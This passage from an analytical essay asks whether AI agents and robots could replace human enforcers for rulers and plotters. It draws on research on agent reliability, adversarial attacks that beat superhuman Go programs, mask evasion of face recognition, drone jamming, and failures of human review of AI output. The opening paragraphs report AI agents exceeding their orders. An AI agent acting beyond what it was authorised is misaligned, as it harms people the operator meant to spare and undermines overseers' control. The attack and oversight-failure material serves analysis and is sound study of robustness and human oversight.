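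These episodes involve very capable models, so skill does not seem to guarantee obedience. They also seem at odds with the finding that recent models break fewer rules. A likely reason is that an agent working for hours on an open-ended problem has far more ways to overstep than one at an airline's service desk. The incidents don't show how common overstepping is. Pan and colleagues decline to calculate rates from such reports because nobody has published how many hours agents worked without incident.

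Even rare disobedience becomes frequent in a large force. If each of 1,000 agents has a 0.1 per cent chance of exceeding its orders on any day, one will do so every day on average. Testing can't easily rule this out, because after 1,000 days of testing without a violation, the true rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent a day, or three violations a day across the force. A ruler could tolerate that if the agents were only reading files they shouldn't, but one unauthorised arrest of a general could be fatal to the ruler.

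Stalin's secret police killed on an enormous scale, but they asked permission before exceeding their limits, even for 50 extra sentences. An AI agent that exceeds its orders would give a ruler a problem he has less often with reluctant soldiers, who mostly do less than they are told. It also would not restore the check that soldiers provide when they refuse orders. A soldier who stays home spares the people he might have shot, while an agent that exceeds its orders may harm people the ruler wanted to leave alone.

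### From office tests to coercion

Of the enforcement jobs considered earlier, administering benefits is the closest to what researchers have tested. The agents on τ-bench had to check identities, apply a policy and pay the right amount, which is much of what a benefits official does. But the evidence covers only 26 airline tasks, and Rabanser and colleagues tried only one software set-up for each set of tasks. Cases involving missing papers or complicated families could be much harder.

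The tests are much weaker evidence of how agents would handle detention or crowd control. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A computer can score every METR task, no other agents are involved, resources are seldom scarce, and few tasks punish a mistake. Police work differs on every count. People may still disagree a year later about whether a commander should have dispersed a march, and a shooting cannot be undone. Rabanser and colleagues also tested agents only against accidental faults, not against people trying to defeat them.

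These studies also did not assess agents' values, so their results do not show whether an agent would refuse an order that a conscientious official would refuse. An agent that carried out every such order correctly could get the highest reliability score.

Test results also go out of date. Pan and colleagues argue that evidence of reliability applies only to the exact system tested, so any change to the model, its instructions or its tools means retesting the affected parts. An airline can do this before it switches to a new version, but a ruler who hurriedly gave his agents new instructions during an uprising would be relying on an untested version.

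## Can AI enforcers withstand people who try to defeat them?

The tests of AI agents measured accidental failures, such as a broken tool or an oddly worded request. People who face arrest have good reason to cause failures on purpose, and a machine's average score is weak evidence of how it will handle deliberate attempts to defeat it.

Suppose a robot guard always fails in one situation, which arises by chance once in 100,000 encounters. A test of 10,000 ordinary encounters has about a 90 per cent chance of missing the flaw. But an intruder who knows about it can create the situation and make the guard fail every time. If situation x arises with probability P(x) and the machine fails in it with probability f(x), ordinary testing estimates the sum of P(x) × f(x) over all situations. The failure rate against a well-informed opponent is instead the largest f(x) among the situations he can create.

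Looking for such a flaw is more worthwhile when the machines are identical, because a trick that fools one will probably fool all of them until somebody repairs the software. If each attempt has a one in 1,000 chance of finding a trick that works, the chance that somebody will have found one is 63 per cent after 1,000 attempts and 99 per cent after 5,000.

### Go programs that lose to bad players

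Go is a board game in which players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. It should be easy to build a robust Go program, because the best programs are far stronger than any human, the rules never change, and an opponent can only place a stone or pass.

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a program solely to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The attacker practised against a frozen copy of KataGo and could use KataGo's neural network to predict its replies. It first learned to trick KataGo into ending the game too early. After the researchers blocked that trick, a new attacker learned to lure KataGo into building a large ring of stones, which the attacker then captured. This second attacker won 97 per cent of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions before each move, which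 made KataGo much stronger than the best human players. It still won 72 per cent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions before each move.

The attacker plays Go poorly enough that amateurs can beat it. Training the attacker took about 14 per cent as much computing power as training KataGo. During these games, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stayed above 99 per cent until shortly before it lost the ring, so an operator who relied on KataGo to flag doubtful cases would have had almost no warning.

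Two other superhuman programs had the same weakness, and the attacker won 6.1 and 3.5 per cent of its games against them without further training. A Go expert on the research team learned the trick from game records and used it, without a computer's help, to win over 90 per cent of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody had exploited the flaw before. Years of ordinary use are therefore weak evidence that a system has no such flaws.

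KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. The original attacker soon lost nearly every game, but after more training it won 47 per cent of games against the repaired program when that program examined 4,096 positions per move. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) then tested three repairs in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* The first was KataGo's continued training on known tricks, the second was nine rounds in which an attacker and a defender took turns to improve, and the third was a new Go program with a different kind of neural network.

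| Repair | Positions examined per move | Games won by a new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Training on known tricks, December 2023 version | 512 | 91% |
| Training on known tricks, December 2023 version | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known tricks, May 2024 version | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds of attack and repair | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

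The 91 per cent came from a new trick that exploited a rule about repeated positions. All the other attackers used variations on the ring, which humans found no harder to defend against than the original. In a comment on *Beyond the Board*, a post about the research, KataGo's developer suggested a reason: rings are rare when the program plays itself, so it has little data on them, and there are so many kinds that each attacker finds only one or two.

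The repairs did make attacks harder. The attacker that won 81 per cent of games when the nine-round defender examined 512 positions per move won only 4 per cent when the defender examined 4,096. Learning to resist new attacks during the nine rounds also took only one-eighteenth of the computing power needed to find them. But training that attacker took less than 5 per cent of the computing power used in all of the defender's training. In the peer-reviewed version of April 2025, Tseng and colleagues still concluded that none of the defences withstood attackers that adapted to them.

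Research from 2026 is mixed. *Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested several ways of training programs for a two-player game. Practice against varied opponents made the programs harder to exploit, but a new opponent trained against any one of them eventually won more than half its games. *GPT-Red* (2026) is more encouraging. It trained an attacking language model alongside several defenders, partly on prompt injection, which means planting text that gets a model to follow an outsider's instructions. The defenders' scores on separate tests rose almost steadily. Rising scores don't prove that the defenders are safe, though, because KataGo's repairs also looked good until somebody trained a new attacker against the finished program.

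The Go attackers had a large advantage because they could practise without limit against a copy of their opponent. Protesters would lack this advantage, since a ruler can keep his software secret. Secrecy protects him less if he buys the same product as other governments, or if a foreign intelligence service obtains a copy and practises against it.

### Masks

The pandemic provided an accidental test of facial recognition against disguise. In July 2020 NIST found that even the best of 89 algorithms from before the pandemic had error rates of 5 to 50 per cent on masked faces. By December some developers had cut their errors as much as tenfold, and the best algorithms were wrong 2.4 to 5 per cent of the time, according to NIST's *Face Recognition Software Shows Improvement in Recognizing Masked Faces*. These tests used digitally drawn masks and compared one photograph with another, which is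 easier than searching a large database.

Masks still make face searches noticeably less accurate. *Masked Face Recognition under Different Backbones* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested software intended for airport security checks. In searches of 10,000 faces, the best model ranked the right person first for 91 per cent of masked faces and nearly 99 per cent of unmasked ones. With 100,000 faces, the figures were 84 and 97 per cent. *MGFace* (Che, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports scores from just over 80 to just over 90 per cent on another set of masked faces, depending on the underlying software.

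False matches are a further problem. In one-to-one comparisons, Zhang and colleagues' best model was about 90 per cent accurate on masked faces at a threshold that wrongly accepts one stranger in 10,000. At that rate, comparing a face with 100,000 photographs would wrongly match it to about ten strangers. London's live cameras have a far lower false-match rate, so police who also want to identify masked people must accept many more false matches or many more misses.

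Retraining can make a model more accurate on masked faces with little loss of accuracy on unmasked ones. When Zhang and colleagues added masked faces to the training of one mid-sized model, and adjusted some other settings, its accuracy on masked faces rose from 73 to 85 per cent. Its accuracy on unmasked faces fell by 0.15 percentage points.

The state also gets many chances to identify the same person. If software misses a masked protester half the time and the misses are independent, she has about a one in 1,000 chance of getting through ten protests unidentified. Her real chance is better, because the same mask hides the same features each time. Police can also store the footage and search it again when the software improves. London's police said in 2024 that retrospective searches could work on masked offenders, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police increase use of facial recognition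 amid UK anti-immigration riots*. Statewatch's *England police use of facial recognition technology growing rapidly* (2026) reports that London's police first used live facial recognition at a protest in May 2026.

### Hong Kong, 2019

Protesters in Hong Kong did not know how much the cameras could see, so they tried to avoid every kind of tracking. They wore masks, hid from cameras behind umbrellas and took care not to leave phone or travel records. They also attacked new "smart" lamp posts with cameras and sensors. CNN (2019) reported that protesters toppled one lamp post and damaged 19, while other accounts say they cut down all 20. Defense One's *Why Hong Kong Protesters Are Sawing Down Sensor-Laden Lampposts* (2019) notes that nobody had proved or disproved that the lamp posts could recognise faces.

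After the attacks, the company that provided the government's lamp posts ended its contract because of the damage and the threats to its staff, according to Privacy International's *Hong Kong protesters cut down and study the city's smart lampposts*. When police arrived, crowds also scattered and gathered again elsewhere, which better recognition software would not have prevented.

The Hong Kong authorities could punish people for trying to evade them, so their technology did not have to defeat the protesters' methods. Hong Kong Free Press (2019) reported that police arrested a student leader who had bought ten laser pointers, which protesters used to distract officers and blind cameras. Police held him on suspicion of possessing offensive weapons, then released him unconditionally. That October the government used emergency powers to ban masks at protests. Many people ignored the ban, but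 police eventually arrested more than 10,000 people in connection with the protests, mostly by catching them in person.

### Bans and extra sensors

Evasion is safest when many harmless people have their own reasons to do the same thing. A mask ban, for example, lets police act against someone they cannot identify, but how well it picks out opponents depends on how many other people wear masks. Suppose a city centre contains 1,000 opponents, 800 of them masked, and 100,000 other people. If 2 per cent of the others wear masks, 29 per cent of masked people are opponents. If 60 per cent of the others do, as they might in a flu season, the share falls to 1.3 per cent.

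Democracies have also restricted masks. Whetton (2025), in *Legislating against concealing identity at protests*, describes a British offence of concealing one's identity in areas the police designate. To designate an area, an officer need only reasonably believe that a protest there is likely to involve some offence and that the designation would help prevent it. Whetton objects that this forces everyone to uncover their faces because of what a few might do.

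States can also identify people without seeing their faces. The Marshall Project's *The Real Problem With Banning Masks at Protests* (2024) lists number-plate readers, phone data, tattoos and the way a person walks, and suggests that these may make mask bans unnecessary. If three sensors each miss half their targets independently, only one target in eight escapes all three. But if police act whenever any sensor reports a match, they also act on the false matches of all three. Requiring matches from at least two sensors removes most of the false matches but lets half the targets escape.

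### Jamming in Ukraine

The drone war in Ukraine is a much faster contest, with far more money on both sides. Jammers drown out the radio link between a drone and its pilot. In 2024 a Ukrainian official told Reuters that most units flying small attack drones hit their targets only 30 to 50 per cent of the time, and new pilots as little as 10 per cent, mainly because of jamming. The Christian Science Monitor reported that the official predicted hit rates of about 80 per cent with AI.

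Ukraine responded to jamming by letting drones finish attacks without their pilots. Trench Art, a publication on the war, reports that AI guidance spread through small drones in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing ones in 2026. In Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025), a pilot says his unit could not have hit an apparent tank 20 kilometres away without AI guidance. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) describes drones that navigate without satellite signals by comparing the ground below with stored images. *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the American think tank CSIS, reports that autonomous navigation makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed.

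Much of this evidence comes from Ukrainian officials and soldiers, who have reason to praise their own weapons. The autonomy is also narrow, since in May 2026 machine guidance covered only the last several hundred metres, according to United24 Media's *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets* (2026). A tank's distinctive shape also makes it easier to identify than a protest organiser, who looks much like the people around her.

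Neither side keeps a technical advantage for long. IEEE Spectrum's *How Ukraine's Killer Drones Are Beating Russian Jamming* describes an Estonian team whose anti-jamming device was obsolete within three months. CSIS warns that target-recognition software constantly needs new data as the enemy changes its disguises. Euromaidan Press' *Russia is bolting jammers onto its Shahed drones* reports that Russia has since fitted jammers to some of its attack drones to protect them from interceptors, with mixed early results.

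The same problem could push a ruler facing domestic opponents to give his robots more autonomy than he wanted. If his opponents can jam the link to his robots, he can let the robots decide for themselves, but he can then no longer correct a mistake or call off an attack.

Machines can also all fail at once if they depend on the same outside service. On 1 February 2026 the American company SpaceX blocked Russian forces in Ukraine from using Starlink, its satellite internet service. According to the Institute for the Study of War's *Russia’s Quest to Intensify the Theater-Wide Battlefield Air Interdiction Campaign* (2026), the block soon began to degrade Russia's ability to hit supply lines at longer ranges but was unlikely to stop the campaign. If a ruler replaces his soldiers with machines that need a foreign service, the service's owner gains the power to refuse him that his soldiers used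 to have.

### Who adapts faster?

Defenders can usually repair a weakness they know about. The best software for recognising masked faces improved greatly within months, and KataGo learned to beat the original attacker. Attackers then only need to find another weakness, which in Go took a small fraction of the defender's computing power. They have the advantage when a single success is enough, but a long contest favours the state, which has the money and time to retrain its software, buy new sensors and imprison the people who found the last trick.

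Human enforcers have different weaknesses. Opponents can bribe, shame, befriend or persuade them, as protesters have often tried to do with soldiers. But it is hard to deceive a thousand people with one trick, because they notice different things and warn each other. Tseng and colleagues point out that people can easily teach a novice to defend against the ring attack, while KataGo kept losing to new versions of it even after training on many examples.

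A plotter also takes a risk each time he tries to win someone over. If each guard he approaches has a 2 per cent chance of reporting him, he has about a 0.2 per cent chance of approaching 300 guards without being reported. If the guards are machines, he might need only the three engineers who control their software, and at the same risk per person he would have a 94 per cent chance of not being reported. Although machines cannot take bribes, bribery becomes more practical when only a few people control them.

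### What evasion does to the threshold

Surveillance can remain useful even when many people evade it. A system that misses half of all masked protesters still gives the police thousands of names, and it may identify the others later. Even successful evasion hinders protesters, because people who leave their phones at home and hide their faces find it harder to organise and to trust each other. A ruler who mainly wants to keep opponents cautious and divided may therefore need a system only slightly more reliable than if nobody tried to evade it.

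There is much less room for failure when controlling a determined crowd. If soldiers would refuse to act on one critical evening in 20, machines that never refuse are an improvement only if the chance that the crowd has found a way to disable them is below 5 per cent, however well they perform on ordinary days. Repairing the software the next morning is too late if the ruler has already fled. Buying machines from several suppliers would reduce the danger, but separate products can share a flaw, since the ring attack worked on Go programs from different developers.

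A ruler who is willing to kill indiscriminately still needs machines that his opponents cannot jam, block or take over, but they can be much less accurate. Disguises and decoys work by making it hard to tell people apart, so they don't protect anyone from a weapon that fires at everyone in a square. Evasion therefore limits a ruler most when he needs to spare bystanders, for instance because his own supporters are among them.

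## Can a small loyal staff supervise machines that make mistakes?

A ruler whose machines are too unreliable to work alone can keep a small, loyal staff to correct them. In this hybrid enforcement, the machines do most of the work, while the staff handles doubtful cases and takes over when the machines fail. The machines can therefore be less reliable than they would need to be without the staff.

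The American military's Maven Smart System suggests how few people might be needed. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) reports that twenty people using Maven to identify targets performed about as well as a targeting cell from the Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. But Maven only helps to choose targets, and other people still have to attack them.

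The accuracy of the combination depends on three things. Let p be the machine's error rate, a the share of its errors that fall among the cases people review, and q the share of those errors that the reviewers catch. If reviewers never spoil a correct decision, the final error rate is:

p × (1 − a × q)

*Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) uses a version in which people review everything, so a is 1. A small staff can't do that. Suppose a machine gets 1,000 out of 10,000 cases wrong, and the staff have time to review 2,000. If they choose cases at random, they will see about 200 of the errors, and correcting them all will still leave an error rate of about 8 per cent. If the machine can pick out 2,000 doubtful cases that contain 800 of the errors, correcting all 800 lowers the rate to 2 per cent. If the staff notice only half of the 800, the rate is 6 per cent.

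### What a quick review saves

The staff time needed is the number of cases, multiplied by the share reviewed and the minutes per review. The surveillance tool in the imaginary country of ten million flagged 108,900 people, of whom 9,000 were real opponents. Reviewing every flag for ten minutes would take 18,150 hours, or about ten full-time staff for a year. At 20 seconds each, as Lavender's users reportedly spent, it would take 605 hours, which is about four months' work for one person. (Kahn and colleagues think the reports of such hasty reviews in Gaza were probably wrong.)

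Suppose a ten-minute review works as well as the second check in the earlier example, removing 90 per cent of the wrong flags and 10 per cent of the right ones. A 20-second review removes only obvious mistakes, say 10 per cent of the wrong flags.

| Review of each flag | Staff hours | Real opponents left on the list | Other people left on the list | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 9,000 | 99,900 | 8.3% |
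| 20 seconds | 605 | 9,000 | 89,910 | 9.1% |
| Ten minutes | 18,150 | 8,100 | 9,990 | 44.8% |

The quick review saves 17,545 hours, but it corrects very few of the machine's mistakes and leaves 79,920 more harmless people on the list. If the police then arrest everyone on the list, with two officers spending two hours on each arrest, the extra arrests would take about 320,000 officer-hours, 18 times what the quick review saved. The quick review makes more sense for a ruler who mainly wants a human signature on each decision.

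### Choosing which cases to review

The ruler could manage with fewer than ten reviewers if the machine reliably identified its doubtful cases. *READY or Not* (2026) describes a way to choose which of an AI agent's results people should review, so that agent and reviewers together reach a target reliability at the lowest cost. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reports that, in that work, two systems whose accuracy differed by only 0.3 percentage points needed people to review 39.2 and 29.6 per cent of their cases to reach the same 76 per cent reliability. For 108,900 cases at ten minutes each, that would be about 7,100 hours of review for the first system and 5,400 for the second.

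These two systems would score nearly the same on an accuracy test, but one needs a third more staff, probably because it is worse at indicating which of its answers are wrong. Good calibration alone does not guarantee that a system will indicate this well.

Even a good warning signal misses the errors a machine makes with full confidence. *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulated checks on payments of SNAP, the American food benefit. When the AI flagged 60 per cent of the errors it could in principle detect, reviewing only flagged cases was enough for 17 jurisdictions to meet the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary reviews of unflagged cases raised the number to 25. When the AI flagged every detectable error, 21 jurisdictions met the target with flagged reviews alone and 27 with both kinds. A ruler would therefore do well to have his staff check some unflagged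 cases too, because otherwise he would not learn about the machine's confident mistakes until they caused trouble.

### Do reviewers notice the errors?

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system, either by accepting its wrong answers or by failing to act when it gives no warning. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) studied how people solve reasoning puzzles with help from AI. The Next Web's *Wharton researchers coined 'cognitive surrender'* reports that participants accepted 93 per cent of correct AI answers and 80 per cent of incorrect ones. They were also more confident than people who worked without AI.

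Reviewers who accepted the ruler's flags at these rates would leave 8,370 real opponents and 79,920 other people on his list, a precision of 9.5 per cent. They would do only slightly better than the imaginary 20-second reviewers, however long they spent on each case.

Future army officers did much better in an experiment by Kahn and colleagues, who asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American military academy, to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile within a few seconds. The cadets then received advice, sometimes wrong, that they were told came from an AI or a human analyst. After adjusting for other differences, the researchers estimated that cadets followed wrong AI advice about 8 per cent of the time, compared with 18 per cent for a group of 702 young people from nine countries who had attended university.

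Training might explain the difference, but the cadets were also already better at the task. In practice rounds they identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly, while the comparison group got 52 per cent, little better than guessing. Participants also gave an answer before seeing the advice, whereas someone reviewing a list of flags sees the machine's answer first. A ruler could copy the experiment by hiding the machine's answer until the reviewer has given his own, but each review would then take longer.

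Reviewers can also trust a machine too little. In both groups, people rejected correct advice far more often than they accepted wrong advice, perhaps because they were confident in their first answer. Kahn and colleagues give the example of the USS *Vincennes*, an American warship that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. Its combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew did not believe it.

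Reviewers catch some kinds of error more often than others. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, had 2,784 people check figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. The participants, who spent close to a minute on each item on average, caught 82 per cent of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31 per cent of those that required an understanding of the rules for what counted. A benefits reviewer might similarly notice a misspelt name but miss that the software had averaged someone's wages unlawfully.

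People also corrected the AI less often when they had to enter the right figure themselves. If a ruler's staff can confirm an arrest with one click but must write a report to clear a suspect, they will probably confirm too many arrests. Offering a bonus to the most accurate tenth of participants made no consistent difference, though the bonus was only £0.75. People who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so a ruler might get better reviewers by hiring sceptics.

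Much of this evidence comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Those four all tested experts on tasks from their own work, and the studies that did find bias among such experts found much weaker evidence of it. A ruler's reviewers would also be doing their own jobs, but they might have little reason to care whether a stranger was innocent.

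Supervising AI agents seems harder than checking single answers. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, found that people who read a log of an agent's steps missed small errors with large effects. A better display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully change their accuracy. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* cites a similar experiment in which 36 people supervised a coding agent. They were confident but missed hidden defects because they ran generic checks unsuited to finding them.

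### Better machines, lazier reviewers

More accurate machines make fewer errors, but each error is easier to miss. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) points out that human inspectors miss a disproportionate share of rare targets. Reviewers also have less reason to check, because if a machine is wrong once in 1,000 cases, someone who approves everything without reading it will be right 99.9 per cent of the time.

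Paying reviewers by results becomes more expensive as the machine makes fewer mistakes. Suppose a careful review takes effort that the reviewer values at $1 and catches 80 per cent of errors, and the ruler pays a bonus for every case that turns out right. Reviewing carefully raises the chance of a bonus by 0.8 times the machine's error rate. To make the effort worthwhile, the bonus must be at least $12.50 per case if the machine is wrong in 10 per cent of cases, and $1,250 if it is wrong in 0.1 per cent. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* proves that, if pay depends only on observed accuracy, the cost of keeping reviewers attentive grows without limit as AI improves.

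The ruler could get around this by planting cases he knows are wrong and rewarding reviewers who catch them. This works best for errors he can foresee, because someone has to invent the planted cases.

### Would the staff stay loyal?

Rulers have long tried to rely on a few especially loyal units. *Personalization of Power and Mass Uprisings in Dictatorships* (Chin, Song and Wright, 2022) calls security forces personalised when the dictator controls them directly, creates paramilitary units loyal to himself, and promotes or purges officers according to their loyalty. Saddam Hussein, for example, put his younger son in charge of the Special Republican Guard, which included relatives and members of loyal tribes. Such men fight for the ruler partly because they expect to do badly under anyone else.

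Chin and colleagues examined 181 major nonviolent uprisings against dictatorships between 1946 and 2010. Repression was more severe where the security forces were more personalised, even allowing for how repressive the government had been before. The effect was large in the first year of an uprising and had roughly disappeared by the fifth. Loyalty might not explain all of the effect, because a dictator who personalises his forces may also be more willing to order violence.

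Other ways of preventing coups seem to make defection more likely. One is counterbalancing, in which a ruler splits his forces into rival organisations that can stop each other from seizing power. Dworschak reviews research that links counterbalancing to more defection, because it leaves soldiers resentful, poorly coordinated and hard to monitor. Dahl also found more defection where rulers had taken a wide range of precautions against coups.

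These results are compatible with those of Chin and colleagues if the favoured units stay loyal while the others leave. The security forces split in this way in Libya, Syria and Yemen in 2011. When a ruler gives the best pay and equipment to his own guard, the regular army has less to lose if he falls.

Dworschak's own research is about dividing forces for a different reason, to let each one specialise, for instance in riot control or conventional war. For an average country with a very low risk of coups, his model predicts that the chance of defection in a campaign-year falls from 76 per cent with no specialisation to 14 per cent with a moderate amount. Such a low risk is close to an extreme case, and at the median risk his coefficients imply a smaller fall, from about 42 to 16 per cent. Where coup risk was high, more division probably went with more defection. Dworschak acknowledges that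 such comparisons between countries are weak evidence of cause and effect.

A staff supervising machines could resemble any of these forces. Its work would be specialised, and if the machines were effective, its members would have good reason to expect the ruler to win. It would also be easy to personalise, because the ruler might need only 100 people. If one soldier in ten would never refuse an order, an army of 100,000 contains 10,000 such people to choose from.

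Supervisors chosen for loyalty may be less competent. Chin and colleagues argue that this matters little when troops face unarmed protesters, since shooting at a crowd takes little skill. But supervisors have to judge doubtful cases and recognise software faults, so appointing the ruler's relatives would do more harm here than in a palace guard. A ruler who feared his supervisors might also split control of the machines between rival teams, which would recreate the problems of counterbalancing. But he would have few posts to fill, so he could probably find enough people who were both skilled and loyal. If he still had a regular army, it might then be a greater danger to him than the supervisors.

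### What a small staff cannot do

Most of the labour in a campaign of arrests is physical. After the ten-minute review, 18,090 people remain on the imaginary list. Arresting them at four officer-hours each would take about 72,000 hours, or 40 full-time staff for a year. If prisons need one guard on duty for every 20 detainees, and five guards to fill each post around the clock, holding them would require about 4,500 guards, compared with only ten reviewers. Belarus arrested at least 30,000 people during the protests that began in 2020, and software could not have made those arrests. Until robots can arrest and guard people, hybrid enforcement will mainly replace clerks, analysts and lookouts.

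Robots would need people to maintain them. If each of 10,000 robots required two hours of maintenance a week, the ruler would have to employ 500 technicians working 40 hours a week. Any of them could refuse to come in or do the job badly.

Several crises at once could also overwhelm a small staff. Suppose the machines handle 600 cases an hour and refer 10 per cent of them to people. At ten minutes per review, that keeps ten reviewers busy. Unrest in several cities then triples the number of cases, and the unfamiliar conditions raise the doubtful share to 30 per cent. The ruler now needs 90 reviewers. If he still has ten, they can spend only 67 seconds on each case. Better machines would help, but a larger workload can outweigh the improvement. In an example from *Flow-by-Flow*, a review agency halves its error rate but receives three times as many applications, so it makes 50 per cent more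 harmful approvals.

Each remaining person also becomes harder to replace. If 100 supervisors control machines that do the work of 10,000 soldiers, each accounts for 1 per cent of the force instead of 0.01 per cent. The ruler can afford to pay them well, since paying each one ten times a soldier's wage would cost only a tenth of the old payroll. But he can't be sure that money will keep them loyal. In 1958 Iraqi units mobilised to support the king of Jordan marched on Baghdad instead and overthrew their own monarchy. Supervisors who turned on the ruler would have far fewer colleagues to win over than the officers who led those units did.

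The ruler could depend less on the supervisors by letting the machines act unless somebody intervenes, as MiDAS did with its fraud findings. If the supervisors stayed home, the machines would keep working, but nobody would correct their errors. If the machines wait for approval instead, a supervisor can refuse any doubtful case and pass the refusal off as an honest mistake.

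## Does partial, error-prone replacement already weaken the refusal check?

For some years, a ruler will most likely rely on a mix of soldiers and machines. This force can fail when machines break down as well as when soldiers refuse orders, so adding machines won't necessarily help the ruler.

Suppose a leader has ten units of soldiers and needs at least six of them to carry out an order. If each unit complies half the time, independently of the others, the order succeeds 38 per cent of the time. If he replaces four of the units with machines that work 70 per cent of the time, the order succeeds 58 per cent of the time, because even these unreliable machines carry out orders more often than the soldiers they replaced.

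Soldiers seldom decide independently, though. Suppose instead that the human units either all comply or all refuse, with an even chance of each. The order then succeeds half the time whether the ruler has no machines or four, because six willing human units can carry it out alone and four machines can't. He needs eight machines to raise his chance to 75 per cent.

Machines may also fail together, because they can share a weakness. The table shows how often the order succeeds under each assumption.

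| Machines among the ten units | Every unit independent | Soldiers act as one, machines fail separately | Soldiers act as one, machines fail as one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 38% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | 58% | 50% | 50% |
| 5 | 64% | 50% | 35% |
| 6 | 69% | 55% | 70% |
| 8 | 78% | 75% | 70% |
| 10 | 85% | 85% | 70% |

The effect of faulty machines depends on how refusal spreads among soldiers. Each machine helps the ruler a little if soldiers decide separately whether to refuse, but the first five gain him nothing if the soldiers all obey or refuse together. If those five machines share a fault, he is worse off than with none, because he needs both the soldiers and the machines, and either group can stop him.

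The more units an order requires, the longer a ruler depends on both groups as he replaces soldiers with machines. If he needs eight units out of ten, he depends on both whenever he has three to seven machines, and his chance of success is 35 per cent. A plotter who needs only three units, and can count on the rest to stay out of it, succeeds if either group works. With three to seven machines, his chance is 85 per cent, compared with 50 per cent if he relied on soldiers alone. Partial replacement therefore seems more dangerous in a coup, which may need few units, than in the occupation of a whole country.

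### How refusal spreads

Real soldiers decide partly on their own and partly by what other soldiers do. *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (Granovetter, 1978) describes this kind of behavior by giving each person a threshold, which is the number or share of others who must do something before he will do it too. Its main example is a riot, but it also covers strikes, where being one of only a few strikers is risky. Joining a mutiny is also risky when few others do.

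Granovetter imagines 100 people in a square. One will riot even if nobody else does, one will join if one other person has, one will join if two have, and so on up to 99. The first person breaks a window, the second joins him, and eventually all 100 are rioting. If we replace the person who needs one other rioter with someone who needs two, the first person still breaks a window, but nobody joins him. The two crowds are almost identical, so we can infer very little from the outcome about what most people in them wanted.

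If these were 100 soldiers deciding whether to refuse, the ruler could stop the mutiny by replacing one man, provided he knew which. He might not even need to know if he replaced ten at random with machines that never refuse. Refusal would then stop at the first machine, after an average of only about eight soldiers had refused.

That example is fragile because removing a single soldier can stop the chain of refusals. We can build a sturdier one with Granovetter's general rule. Let r be the share of the force that has refused so far, and F(r) the share whose thresholds are no higher than r. In the next round, a share F(r) refuses, and the process stops when F(r) equals r. Suppose one soldier in ten will refuse whatever the others do, and the thresholds of the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent. Then F(r) is 0.1 + 0.9r, and without machines everybody ends up refusing.

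The ruler now replaces 20 of the 100 soldiers with machines, again at random. Suppose the remaining 80 soldiers watch the whole force, including the machines, and count a stopped machine as one more unit no longer helping the ruler.

| What the soldiers see | Share of remaining soldiers who refuse |
|---|---|
| A force with no machines | 100% |
| 20 machines, all working | 36% |
| 20 machines, six of them stopped | 55% |
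| 20 machines, all stopped | 100% |

Here the machines make up a fifth of the force, but while all 20 run, they also keep almost two-thirds of the soldiers obedient, so machine faults lead soldiers to refuse. If six machines stop, about 15 more soldiers refuse, and if a fault stops all 20, the general mutiny returns.

All of this assumes that soldiers care what the machines do. If they considered only what other soldiers do, they would all refuse in every row. A soldier who fears that his comrades will arrest him may watch only them. One who wants to be on the winning side will also take account of machines that can hold a building.

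Macy and Evtushenko (2020) point out in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that Granovetter did not test his model on real events, and they question his assumption that people follow their thresholds exactly. In their simulations, people sometimes act a little too early or too late, with an average error rate of about 3 per cent. These errors let a movement get past gaps between people's thresholds that would otherwise stop it. When thresholds averaged 25 per cent of the group, only about a quarter of 100-person groups reached almost full participation without errors, while all of them eventually did with errors.

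So removing a few soldiers from a large army is a less dependable way to prevent mutiny than Granovetter's square suggests. But Macy and Evtushenko found that groups of ten remained very unpredictable even with errors, since they have fewer members who might act out of turn. A ruler who has cut his staff to a handful is less likely to face a refusal that nobody planned. (A machine that breaks down in front of everyone could start one by accident, if the soldiers mistook the breakdown for a decision.)

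A ruler also can't easily find out his soldiers' thresholds. In *Sparks and prairie fires*, Kuran (1989) argues that people who dislike their government hide it while the opposition looks weak. A government that seems unshakeable can then lose its support after a slight rise in the apparent size of the opposition, perhaps caused by something trivial. *Now out of Never* applies the idea to Eastern Europe in 1989, where people who kept quiet misled everyone, including themselves, about the chance of a successful uprising.

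Machines could prolong this kind of silence, since a parade of working robots makes the opposition look weaker than it is, but they don't change what people privately think. A ruler who judged by outward obedience might decide he needed only a few machines, then discover during a revolt that he needed many more.

### Picking the winning side

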